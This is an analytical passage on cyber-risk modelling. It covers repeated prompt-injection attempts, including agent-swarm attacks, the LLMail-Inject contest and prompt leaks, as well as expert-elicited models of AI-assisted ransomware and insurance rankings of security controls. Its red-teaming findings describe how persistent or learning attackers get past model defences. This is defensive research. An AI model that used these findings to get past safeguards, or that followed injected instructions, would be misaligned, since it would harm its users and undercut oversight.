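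That choice can change which control ranks first. The email assistant introduced earlier faces 200 attempts a year with a 2% success rate, for four loss events at $25,000 each. The filter removes $50,000 of expected loss and the response plan $48,000. If the attempts instead come from four attackers who each make up to 50 and stop once they succeed, the company should expect about 2.5 loss events. The filter halves the success rate per attempt, which reduces the expected number of events to about 1.6 and removes about $24,100 of expected loss. The response plan still saves $12,000 per event, or about $30,500 in total, so it now ranks first.

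### Why attempts are not independent

In the formula, every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. In practice, some targets are much easier than others. If half of all targets are immune and attempts on the other half succeed 4% of the time, the average success rate is still 2%, but 50 attempts per target succeed against only 43% of targets, and more attempts could never raise that above 50%.

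Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, show this kind of flattening. Narisetty and colleagues quote attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who finds out what nearly worked has better odds next time. In Deep and colleagues' tests, long runs of failed attacks ended in sudden, almost complete leaks. The defence that lasted 277 rounds had revealed only a trace of its instructions in the first 25, so its early results gave little warning of the leak.

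In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested models in 100 scenarios in which 16 AI agents shared notes and tried to make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after 320, the largest number tested. If the success rate per attempt had stayed constant, resistance after 320 attempts would have been about 74%. The lower observed figure would be consistent with the attackers learning from earlier attempts, although with only 100 scenarios the difference may be partly chance.

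The attacker's skill mattered at least as much as the number of attempts. Gemini 4 Argon was both the attacker and the target in those tests. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked it with less capable Gemini models instead, they succeeded in almost none of the scenarios within 150 attempts. A defence can therefore become less effective simply because attackers get access to a better model. The figures don't translate directly into losses, because most of the actions that the attackers tried to trigger were harmless and the researchers had switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models.

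Results vary just as much among people who attack by hand. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest, run by Microsoft researchers and others, to hijack a simulated email assistant. Fewer than 1% of the submissions in the main phase succeeded. Yet at one level, between 17% and 60% of the teams that tried eventually got through, depending on the defence. Against a text classifier, successful teams failed an average of 89 times first, with a standard deviation of 426. If every try had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be close to the average. The much wider spread means that some teams succeeded almost at once and a few needed thousands of tries.

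### What a costlier attack is worth

A control can be worth buying even if attackers can break it. Most attackers eventually give up, and a control that makes attacks harder will deter some of them. Even Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop some unsophisticated attacks.

The email contest supports this reply. Successful teams made an average of 89 failed attempts against the text classifier, 159 against a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and 506 against a second language model acting as a judge. At that level, 60% of teams beat the classifier alone and 17% beat all the defences combined. In a later phase with stronger defences, no team beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues offered prizes, gave feedback on each submission and didn't penalise failure, so real attackers may well give up sooner.

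An expected-loss model can include this by treating attackers with different levels of persistence separately:

loss events per year = sum over attacker types of (campaigns per year × chance that a campaign succeeds)

Suppose a company expects 100 campaigns a year, of which 95 stop after one attempt and five continue for 500. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the casual attackers cause 1.9 loss events a year and the persistent ones almost exactly five. The control that reduces the success rate to 0.2% cuts these to about 0.2 and 3.2. It prevents about half of all loss events, well short of the 90% a single-attempt test would show, but that could easily justify its price. Testers can supply the success rates by reporting results at several attempt budgets, as Kurakin and colleagues do, but the numbers of casual and persistent attackers have to come from elsewhere. Insurance claims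 avoid part of this problem because they reflect the effort real attackers made.

A control can also deter attackers from trying. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker $2 and success is worth $500. At a 2% success rate, the attacker needs 50 attempts on average and spends $100, for a profit of $400. If a control cuts the success rate to 0.2%, the attacker needs 500 attempts on average and spends $1,000, so one who knows the odds and cares only about profit won't bother. The control then prevents all loss from such attackers, even though a determined one would eventually get through. But if automation cuts the cost of an attempt to 20 cents, 500 attempts cost only $100. The attack is profitable again, and the control prevents no loss from attackers who are prepared to continue until they succeed.

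## Expert-estimated models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Tests cannot show how many attackers exist, how often each one tries, or what the victims lose, so analysts who need those numbers often have to ask experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure for turning expert opinion into an expected loss. Largely the same group, led by the research organisation SaferAI, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their formula is close to FAIR's:

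expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The result is the loss to all victims worldwide, and the main aim is to estimate how much AI adds to it.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues listed types of attacker, target and method, which gave 560 possible combinations. They removed near-duplicates and implausible combinations, such as amateurs sabotaging a power grid, and favoured attacks that were already common. The remaining nine range from an amateur's invoice fraud against a company to a state agency's theft of weapons designs. They mostly left out entirely new kinds of attack, arguing that these probably make up little of the risk over the next 12 months.

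They then split each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or gaining administrator rights. The model includes a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. The attack's chance of success is the product of the stages' probabilities, each conditional on success at the stage before. If an attacker can try two independent routes through a stage, with success rates of 50% and 40%, the attacker has a 70% chance of getting through.

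### Ransomware against smaller companies

The scenario with the fullest published numbers involves criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They enter through an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing system, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help:

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
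|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Initial access | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Execution (running the attacker's code) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collection of data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
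| Command and control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Exfiltration (sending the data out) | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Average ransom, counting victims who pay nothing | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1,500,000 |

The most likely values combine as follows:

1. Ten groups making 200 attempts each gives 2,000 attempts a year.
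2. The stage probabilities multiply to 6.4%, so about 128 attempts succeed.
3. Each success costs $165,000 in ransom and $650,000 in recovery, or $815,000.
4. The total is about $104 million a year. The researchers round the damage to $0.8 million and get $102 million.

Each input depends on its own series of guesses. For the number of groups, the researchers started with 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size, and that 40% of those groups attacked companies of this size. They then assumed that 40% of these attackers both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those that did both got in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten groups.

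The researchers settled on 200 attempts per group per year after three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400. The calculation that gave 350 starts from records of a few successful attacks per affiliate per year, treats an affiliate as one person, and multiplies by ten for the group. This is inconsistent with their estimate of the number of groups, which counted a whole group as one affiliate. Counting the same way here would have given about 35 attempts a year, less than half their 5th percentile.

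### From benchmark scores to risk factors

To add AI to the model, the researchers linked each uncertain factor to one of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked a few across the range. For each task, they asked what value the factor would take if that were the hardest task the attackers' AI could reliably solve.

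Some of the links between the benchmarks and the model's estimates are weak. For example, the estimated chance that a victim pays the ransom depends on Cybench scores because the benchmark's cryptography puzzles might indicate how well the attackers encrypt files. The researchers concede that neither benchmark is well suited to assessing ransom negotiations.

Placing a real AI system on this scale is also awkward. In the best BountyBench result the researchers knew of, OpenAI's Codex, running the model o3, found five of the flaws. Ranked from easiest to hardest, these were 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. The researchers added the ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated Codex as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and none of the harder ones. But it had found only two of those 14, along with three harder ones. The experts' answers therefore describe an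 AI with different abilities from the Codex system they are meant to represent.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, a structured way of collecting expert judgement:

1. Each expert works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
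2. The experts discuss their reasons in a moderated workshop.
3. Each expert then gives a second, final set of estimates.

Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. The panel covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender.

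The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attempts and the number of groups. Some expected AI to lead to more attempts by automating the slowest technical work, while others thought that groups would hold back to avoid attention. Some argued that the main barrier to new groups was joining a ransomware scheme, a barrier that AI doesn't remove. They cited LockBit, a well-known scheme that had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin.

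Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should give wider ranges if they take their colleagues seriously. Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between distance from the average and width of range for each expert, and the results ran from 0.08 to 0.8. The low correlations suggest that some experts were confident despite disagreeing with the group, though they may be right, since nobody yet knows the true values. The researchers also tested a specialist who reviewed one of the models by replacing three of the 12 probabilities he reviewed with false values, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that reviewers can catch large errors, but the test involved only one person.

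The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and within 15% at most. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 11. The human panel's estimate of the rise in total loss was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human ones did, possibly because one model played all five, so their opinions were not independent. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low and too certain.

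### Combining the estimates

The model links its quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each quantity and arrows showing which quantities depend on which. The benchmark scores are at the top, with arrows to the number of attackers, the attempts, the stages and the damage. Once the scores are set, a Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for every factor and multiplies them. The network has no arrow from the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more attackers.

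Each draw uses a single expert's estimates, so the average over all draws can depend heavily on one person. If eight experts expect a loss of $100 million and the ninth expects $2 billion, the average is $311 million, and the ninth expert accounts for 71% of it. Something similar seems to have happened with the human panel, whose average lies above the middle half of its distribution.

The published figures for ransomware with AI come from the simulated experts. These are the most likely values:

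| | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| **Product, other stages unchanged** | **$104 million** | **$246 million** | **$555 million** |

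The last row repeats the earlier hand calculation, which is not in the paper. It suggests that AI had more than doubled the loss by October 2025. The success rate for execution falls slightly as the AI improves, which makes no sense. The researchers noticed this fault in the language model's answers more generally.

The simulation gives very different totals. For the AI of October 2025, the most likely loss is $103 million, with a 5th percentile of $8.8 million and a 95th of $1.75 billion. For AI that saturates both benchmarks, it is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The baseline's $102 million is a product of most likely values, which can be much higher than the most likely value of the product. For example, multiplying the stages in the middle column gives a success rate of about 10%, while the most likely value in the simulation is 1.6%. The similarity between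 the baseline's $102 million and the simulated $103 million therefore doesn't show that AI added nothing.

For the AI of October 2025, the upper end of the range is almost 200 times the lower end. The range covers only uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so the 95th percentile of $1.75 billion does not mean that losses would exceed that amount one year in 20. The researchers also warn that the method probably understates heavy tails.

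In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss with the AI of October 2025 was above the baseline, and it rose most in proportion for phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Part of that fall is an artefact, because the language model replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, and this lowered the averages.

None of the four main factors contributed most to the rise in every scenario, and the number of attempts never did. In the hand calculation for ransomware, the higher chance of success accounts for about 57% of the rise on a logarithmic scale, extra groups for 21%, damage for 13% and attempts for 8%. The four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so research on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

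### Which stage would it pay most to defend?

Murray and colleagues say that splitting attacks into stages lets defenders find bottlenecks and set priorities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but says they are useful for ranking risks. Neither paper ranks controls or tests whether the experts' disagreement would change the order of stages.

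The formula alone can't produce such an order. All the stages multiply together, so halving the success rate at any one of them halves the loss. A ranking has to come from assumptions about what a control does at each stage, and different assumptions give opposite results. These are the shares of expected loss removed, using the baseline's most likely values:

| Stage | Success rate | Cut by 10 points | Cut by half | Cut to 50% |
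|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Execution | 50% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Initial access | 60% | 17% | 50% | 17% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 15% | 50% | 23% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 14% | 50% | 29% |
| Impact | 80% | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| Command and control | 90% | 11% | 50% | 44% |

Execution is the best stage to spend on if every control cuts the attacker's chance of success at its stage by ten percentage points, but the worst if every control lowers that chance to the same level.

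Even with the ten-point assumption, the ranking is uncertain. If the baseline ranges are treated as independent bell curves centred on the most likely values, execution has the lowest success rate, and so ranks first, in about half of all draws, and initial access does in about a quarter. At the most likely values, choosing the wrong one of these two makes little difference to the loss. But if execution succeeds 90% of the time and initial access 25%, a ten-point reduction removes 11% of the loss if applied to execution and 40% if applied to initial access.

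The researchers' own breakdown by stage shows where AI helps attackers most. Across scenarios, they highlight execution, impact and initial access. For ransomware, using the most likely values, execution accounts for the largest share of the rise in the success rate with the AI of October 2025, at 41%. With AI that saturates the benchmarks, initial access accounts for the largest share, at 33%. But controls are not necessarily cheap or effective at the stages where attackers have improved.

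The model also overstates the value of controls that act late in an attack, because it counts no loss unless every stage succeeds. A company whose data has been stolen still loses money even if the attacker's encryption fails. Suppose such an incident costs $400,000, compared with $815,000 for a complete attack. Halving the success rate of encryption then removes about 23% of the loss, while halving that of initial access still removes 50%, although the model scores the two as equal.

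The model is also hard for a single company to use because the loss is a worldwide total. If a million companies fit the description of the victims, their average expected loss from this scenario is about $104 a year. To choose a control based on that figure, a company would need to know how its own attempt rate compares with the average. The model seems better suited to governments, or to firms that defend many customers.

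### How quickly the inputs age

The "current" AI in these models scored 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. These were the best results the researchers had in October 2025, though they already suspected that the BountyBench score was out of date. The method requires benchmarks on which the best systems still score well below the maximum, because experts can't judge what an AI can do beyond the hardest task they were shown.

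AI's hacking ability has since grown quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a security task, timed by how long it takes human experts, AI can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate means growth by a factor of 2.8 and the second by a factor of 5.9, so a threat projection made in November would have needed a large upward revision by February.

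AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. Until April 2026, no model had completed even "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, while the next best model completed 16 steps on average. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

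The test conditions affect how these results can be used in a loss model. The network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, and the models worked without human help. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and that rate applies to one simulated network.

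Even so, the result undermines one of the ransomware model's inputs. The researchers assumed that an attempt takes about five days of a person's work, which was their main reason for keeping the baseline near 200 attempts a year. At the $30,000 salary they use for a Russian specialist, five days cost about $600. If an AI can do comparable work for $168, and a group can run many copies at once, staff time no longer limits the number of attempts. The simulated experts expected only 250 attempts per group even with AI that saturates both benchmarks, partly because they thought more attempts would attract the police. That may still be true, but if attempts per group rose to 2,000 with everything else unchanged, the expected loss would be eight times as high.

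Criminals may not get this ability immediately. The ransomware model assumes criminals have unrestricted access to the AI, but OpenAI's public versions have safeguards. Criminals can more easily strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025 these were six to ten months behind the best models in AISI's internal tests. The gap later narrowed, though AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps. An analyst could add a factor for the chance that attackers have access, as the researchers suggest, but it would need frequent revision too.

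Harder tests can extend the scale for a while. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, on one set of real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. But a new benchmark needs new expert estimates, and estimating one scenario takes up to a month of part-time work from people who are hard to recruit.

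Inputs unrelated to AI also go out of date. The researchers cite surveys by the security company Sophos in which the average cost of recovering from ransomware, across companies of all sizes, was about $1.8 million in 2023, $2.7 million in 2024 and $1.5 million in 2025.

As in the chatbot example, an outdated attempt rate or recovery cost leaves the ranking by return unchanged. Faster attacks can change the ranking because they weaken some controls more than others. The researchers cite figures from another security company, Secureworks, showing that the typical time ransomware groups spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to under 24 hours in 2023. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours in the simulation. A monitoring team that responds to alerts within eight hours could interrupt an attack that takes a day, but not one that takes five hours. Fixing the flaw that let the attackers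 in works at either speed. An analyst who updated only the number of attempts would miss this difference and leave the monitoring team at its old place in the ranking.

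## Security controls ranked from insurance claims

Insurance claims show how controls performed against real attackers, so analysts can use them to estimate effectiveness without asking experts or staging attacks. They compare how often companies with and without a control made claims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) counts insurers among the few organisations that can see how controls affect outcomes.

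Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consulting group, published rankings of security controls in 2023 and 2025, both based on its customers' claims. The two rankings are more alike than some press coverage suggested, which gave the impression that a new control had taken first place in 2025. Neither ranking can separate the effect of a control from the habits of the companies that buy it.

### The 2023 ranking

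Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched customers' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted paid claims and "notices of circumstances", reports of events that caused no insured loss. By that count, 9.6% of companies had an incident during the year.

The questionnaire covers 12 categories of control that insurers commonly require. Marsh tested the nine it expected to have a large effect on the number of incidents: multi-factor authentication, endpoint detection, privileged access management, email filtering, patching, hardening, replacement of outdated systems, logging and monitoring, and staff training. It left out backups, incident response planning and supplier risk.

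For each yes-or-no question, Marsh calculated a ratio:

signal strength = incident rate among companies answering no / incident rate among companies answering yes

A signal strength of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often. These were the ten highest:

| Control | Signal strength | Companies with it | Incident rate with it | Incident rate without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
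| Hardening (software enforces secure settings) | 5.58 | 96% | 8.1% | 45.3% |
| Limits on administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% | 7.9% | 17.5% |
| Security monitoring centre | 2.19 | 88% | 8.4% | 18.4% |
| High-severity flaws patched within a week | 2.19 | 24% | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Yearly phishing tests | 1.76 | 89% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
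| Network intrusion detection | 1.67 | 88% | 8.9% | 14.8% |
| Critical flaws patched within a week | 1.57 | 53% | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| Email attachments opened in isolation first | 1.56 | 75% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Round-the-clock monitoring centre | 1.56 | 85% | 8.9% | 13.8% |

The last two columns follow from the others and the overall rate of 9.6%, if all the figures describe the same companies.

Hardening's lead depends on data from the 4% of companies that lacked it. Marsh doesn't give the sample size or any margin of error. In a sample of 1,000, about 40 companies would have lacked hardening and 18 of them would have had an incident, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 3.7 to 8.4. In a sample of 200, only eight companies would have lacked hardening, the interval would run from 2.3 to 14, and hardening's lead over the second control could easily be due to chance.

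Even if the ratio is accurate, most companies can't act on it, because they already have hardening. For them, the highest-ranked control left to add is limits on administrator rights, which about two thirds of companies lacked. The ranking also leaves out the cost of the controls and the size of the losses, so it covers only one factor in an expected-loss model.

Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, did surprisingly badly. Requiring it for remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25, but requiring it for administrator accounts had only 0.85, and for sensitive data 0.84. Taken literally, companies that protected their administrator accounts this way had about 18% more incidents. Companies that said they required it in all three cases had a signal strength of 1.44. Marsh treats values below one as no discernible effect, which is reasonable,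 but it treats values above one as reductions in risk without testing whether they could also be due to chance.

### What changed in 2025

Two versions of Marsh's announcement, both dated 27 August 2025, rank incident response planning differently in its new list of cybersecurity controls. The newswire version, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, places it fourth, behind endpoint detection, logging and monitoring, and awareness training with phishing tests. The version on Marsh's website places it fifth, with hardening also ahead of it. The subheading of Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) wrongly puts it at the top of Marsh's list.

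Using each category's best question for 2023, and the order in which Marsh's website lists the controls for 2025, the places are:

| Control | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hardening | 1 | 1 |
| Privileged access management | 2 | below 5 |
| Endpoint detection | 3 | 2 |
| Logging and monitoring | 4 (tied) | 3 |
| Patching | 4 (tied) | below 5 |
| Awareness training and phishing tests | 6 | 4 |
| Incident response planning | not tested | 5 |

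Hardening, endpoint detection, logging and training are in the same order in both rankings. Incident response planning is new to the list because Marsh hadn't tested it before. The only apparent reversals involve privileged access management and patching, which fell below controls they had previously outranked or tied with.

Those falls may not reflect any change in how well the controls work, because much else changed between the two studies:

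- **The questions.** Marsh updates its questionnaire as threats evolve, as Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks* notes. In 2023, 53% of companies aimed to patch critical flaws within a week. Risk & Insurance compares that with 89% in 2025 that had set a target window for patching them, which looks like the answer to an easier question.
- **The companies.** Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) puts the new sample at thousands of organisations. More of them had the basic controls, with endpoint detection up from 82% to 91%, so the few without it may be a more unusual group than before.
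- **The outcome.** The 2023 study counted notices that led to no insured loss. The 2025 announcement refers to breach-related claims and "material" events, which may be a narrower set.
- **The threat.** One criminal group can account for much of an insurer's record. The insurer At-Bay attributes more than 40% of its ransomware claims in 2025 to a group called Akira, so a ranking based on such a year would largely show which controls stop Akira.

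The statistic may have changed too. Coverage of the 2025 study still refers to signals and signal strength, but Marsh's announcement gives percentages, which imply much smaller effects than before. Companies that rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material event, which corresponds to a signal strength of 1.15, compared with 1.56 for the tenth-ranked control in 2023. Each 25% increase in the share of computers with endpoint detection was associated with a further 10% fall in breach likelihood. If those falls compound, breaches are 34% less likely with full coverage than with none, a signal strength of about 1.5, compared with 2.23 for the most similar question in 2023. Marsh may have started adjusting for other controls, or the differences between companies may have shrunk.

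### A useless control that looks protective

Suppose that half of 1,000 companies are careful and half are careless. Careful companies have a 4% chance of an incident each year and careless ones 16%. A vendor sells a control that does nothing, and 90% of the careful companies buy it, compared with 30% of the careless ones:

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
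| Bought the control | 450 | 150 | 18 + 24 = 42 | 7.0% |
| Did not buy it | 50 | 350 | 2 + 56 = 58 | 14.5% |

The useless control has a signal strength of 2.07, close to the figure for a security monitoring centre. This is confounding, because carefulness affects both who buys the control and who has incidents. If another control prevented a quarter of incidents, and careful and careless companies were equally likely to buy it, its signal strength would be only 1.33, so a company that followed the ranking would buy the useless control instead.

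If a control had no effect, comparing careful companies only with each other, and careless companies only with each other, would show that. Marsh's 2023 study examined each control separately, and Marsh McLennan warns that the ratios can't be multiplied because companies tend to adopt controls together. Multiplying all ten would imply that a company with every control is almost 2,000 times less likely to have an incident than a company with none.

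Confounding is a less convincing explanation for hardening's ratio of 5.58 than for the ratios below 2. For carefulness alone to produce a ratio that high, careless companies would need an incident rate of at least 45%. Such companies may exist, since a company without a control that 96% of its peers have probably lacks others too. But it seems more likely that hardening prevents some incidents, though fewer than the ratio implies.

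Confounding can also hide a benefit. In a hypothetical market, half of companies are frequent targets with a 20% chance of an incident without a particular control, and the rest have a 5% chance. The control halves both rates, but 80% of the frequent targets buy it and only 20% of the others do. Buyers then have an incident rate of 8.5% and non-buyers 8.0%, so a control that halves each buyer's risk appears slightly harmful.

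In *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, Woods and Böhme (2021) found that simple comparisons in published research had linked more security spending, and even installing updates, to higher rates of compromise. They propose correcting this with a causal model that treats threat, exposure and security as separate hidden factors, observable only through indicators. Studies that accounted for threat and exposure found that security did help to explain which organisations were compromised, especially when the studies used several indicators of security.

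A Canadian business survey, *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), shows how ambiguous such comparisons can be. Companies with one or two security employees were about seven percentage points more likely to report an incident than companies with none, but the difference was only marginally significant. Companies may hire security staff after an incident or because they are frequent targets, and companies without any may not notice break-ins, so the result presumably doesn't mean that security staff attract attackers.

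### Incidents and controls missing from the record

Companies have a reason to overstate their controls, because they can lose their insurance if they admit to lacking one. Suppose 60 of every 100 companies have a control and 5% of them have incidents, while 15% of the other 40 do. The incident rate is then 3 times as high without the control. If half of those 40 say they have the control, the incident rate among companies answering "yes" rises to 7.5%, and the measured ratio falls to 2. This error would be smaller for a control that insurers can easily check, so that control could rank above a better one for which they rely on the customer's answer.

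Claims data also leave out some incidents. A company may absorb a small loss itself, and some insurers help to resolve an incident before it becomes a formal claim. These omissions matter most for incident response planning, which acts mainly after an attacker has got in. Marsh McLennan attributes its high rank to "secondary benefits", since planning leads companies to improve their other controls. Well-run companies may also be more likely to rehearse, and may have fewer claims for other reasons. Or rehearsed teams may contain incidents before the losses are worth claiming for, in which case planning lowers severity but the data show it as lower frequency.

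The insured companies are also atypical. The *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* from NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, lists about 4.37 million policies and nearly 50,000 claims for 2024, or roughly one claim per 90 policies. Marsh's incident rate was more than eight times as high, partly because Marsh also counted notices.

Insurers also change the data by acting on it. In *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (2024), a talk to those regulators, Sezaneh Seymour of the insurer Coalition and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh point out that insurers that discover a risk factor stop covering companies with it or require them to fix it. If insurers accept companies without multi-factor authentication only when the rest of their security is excellent, those companies will have few incidents, and the control will look useless. This might explain part of the control's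 poor result in 2023.

Marsh has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells insurance and risk advice. Marsh McLennan (2023) announced that the results would be used in a loss model for its customers. Marsh had also long advocated incident response planning before that control ranked fifth in its data. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but outsiders can't check them because the questionnaires and claims are proprietary.

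### Larger reviews and randomised trials

Woods and Böhme had also asked which security interventions reduce harm, and concluded that "actionable answers are unavailable based on current evidence". Three years later, Woods and Seymour returned to the question in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, 11 of them from industry. They looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. Reducing the attack surface, the parts of a network that an attacker can reach, consistently ranked first, and fast patching ranked second.

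That agreement is weaker than it seems. "Attack surface" combines Marsh's hardening question with closing network ports, simplifying systems and hiding software versions, so the studies agree more on a broad category than on a specific control. Attack surface also partly reflects an organization's size. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. Two of the studies that ranked patching second were joint projects with Marsh and may share incident records.

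Individual findings also conflict. Coalition found that customers running unsupported software were 3.7 times as likely to claim, the largest effect in its study, but no question about outdated systems reached Marsh's top ten. Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%, far more than Marsh found for whole companies. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies roll it out unevenly, or that Marsh's larger customers face attackers who can get around it. They conclude more broadly that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has it. They are somewhat reassured that industry studies favoured routine maintenance over products that someone could sell.

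Few of the 18 studies were designed to establish cause, and none was a randomised trial of whole companies. Ho, Mirian and colleagues have since run a large randomised trial of phishing training within a single healthcare organisation, sending ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Random assignment keeps careful employees from gathering in one group, which removes the main weakness of the claims studies. Their paper, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, concluded that the training offered limited value, though Marsh ranked awareness training with phishing tests fourth that year.

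A smaller trial, reported in *Does Phishing Training Work?*, was more favourable to training. Among about 4,000 employees of a US financial technology company, interactive training raised the reporting of suspicious emails by 37% compared with no training. The two results are compatible if training does more to make employees report phishing than to stop them falling for it. Early reports could help a company contain an attack and avoid a claim. Unlike the claims studies, both trials isolated the effect of training, but they used simulated emails and so did not measure the incidents or losses that appear in claims data.

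### What carries over to AI systems

Some controls in Marsh's list have close counterparts in AI systems. Limits on administrator rights restrict what malicious software can do on an employee's computer, and limits on an AI agent's permissions restrict what it can do after it has read a prompt injection. Both work after the first defence has failed, so it is reasonable to expect both to help. Logging is a less close match, because a monitoring centre may have hours to notice an intruder moving through a network, but an agent can forward a file in seconds. The log may then only help to establish what the agent sent.

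The size of the effect is much harder to transfer. The signal strength of 2.92 for administrator rights corresponds to a 66% lower incident rate, but it describes staff computers in 2020 and 2021, so an analyst could treat 66% as optimistic and discount it heavily. For the chatbot that Moulton and colleagues tested, a $30,000 access control pays for itself if it removes about 10% of expected loss, assuming one attack of each type a year. Even if five sixths of the 66% were due to confounding, the remaining 11% would still just cover the cost. The claims data can therefore be used to support buying access control, but not to rank it against redaction, because Marsh's top ten doesn't include redaction.

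Prompt-injection filters have no comparable claims record, and older controls are a poor guide to them. Woods and Seymour say that none of the controls they reviewed would stop attacks that use faked video of company executives, because the attacker never breaks into the network. Similarly, an injected instruction can misuse access the company deliberately gave the agent, even on a fully patched and hardened system.

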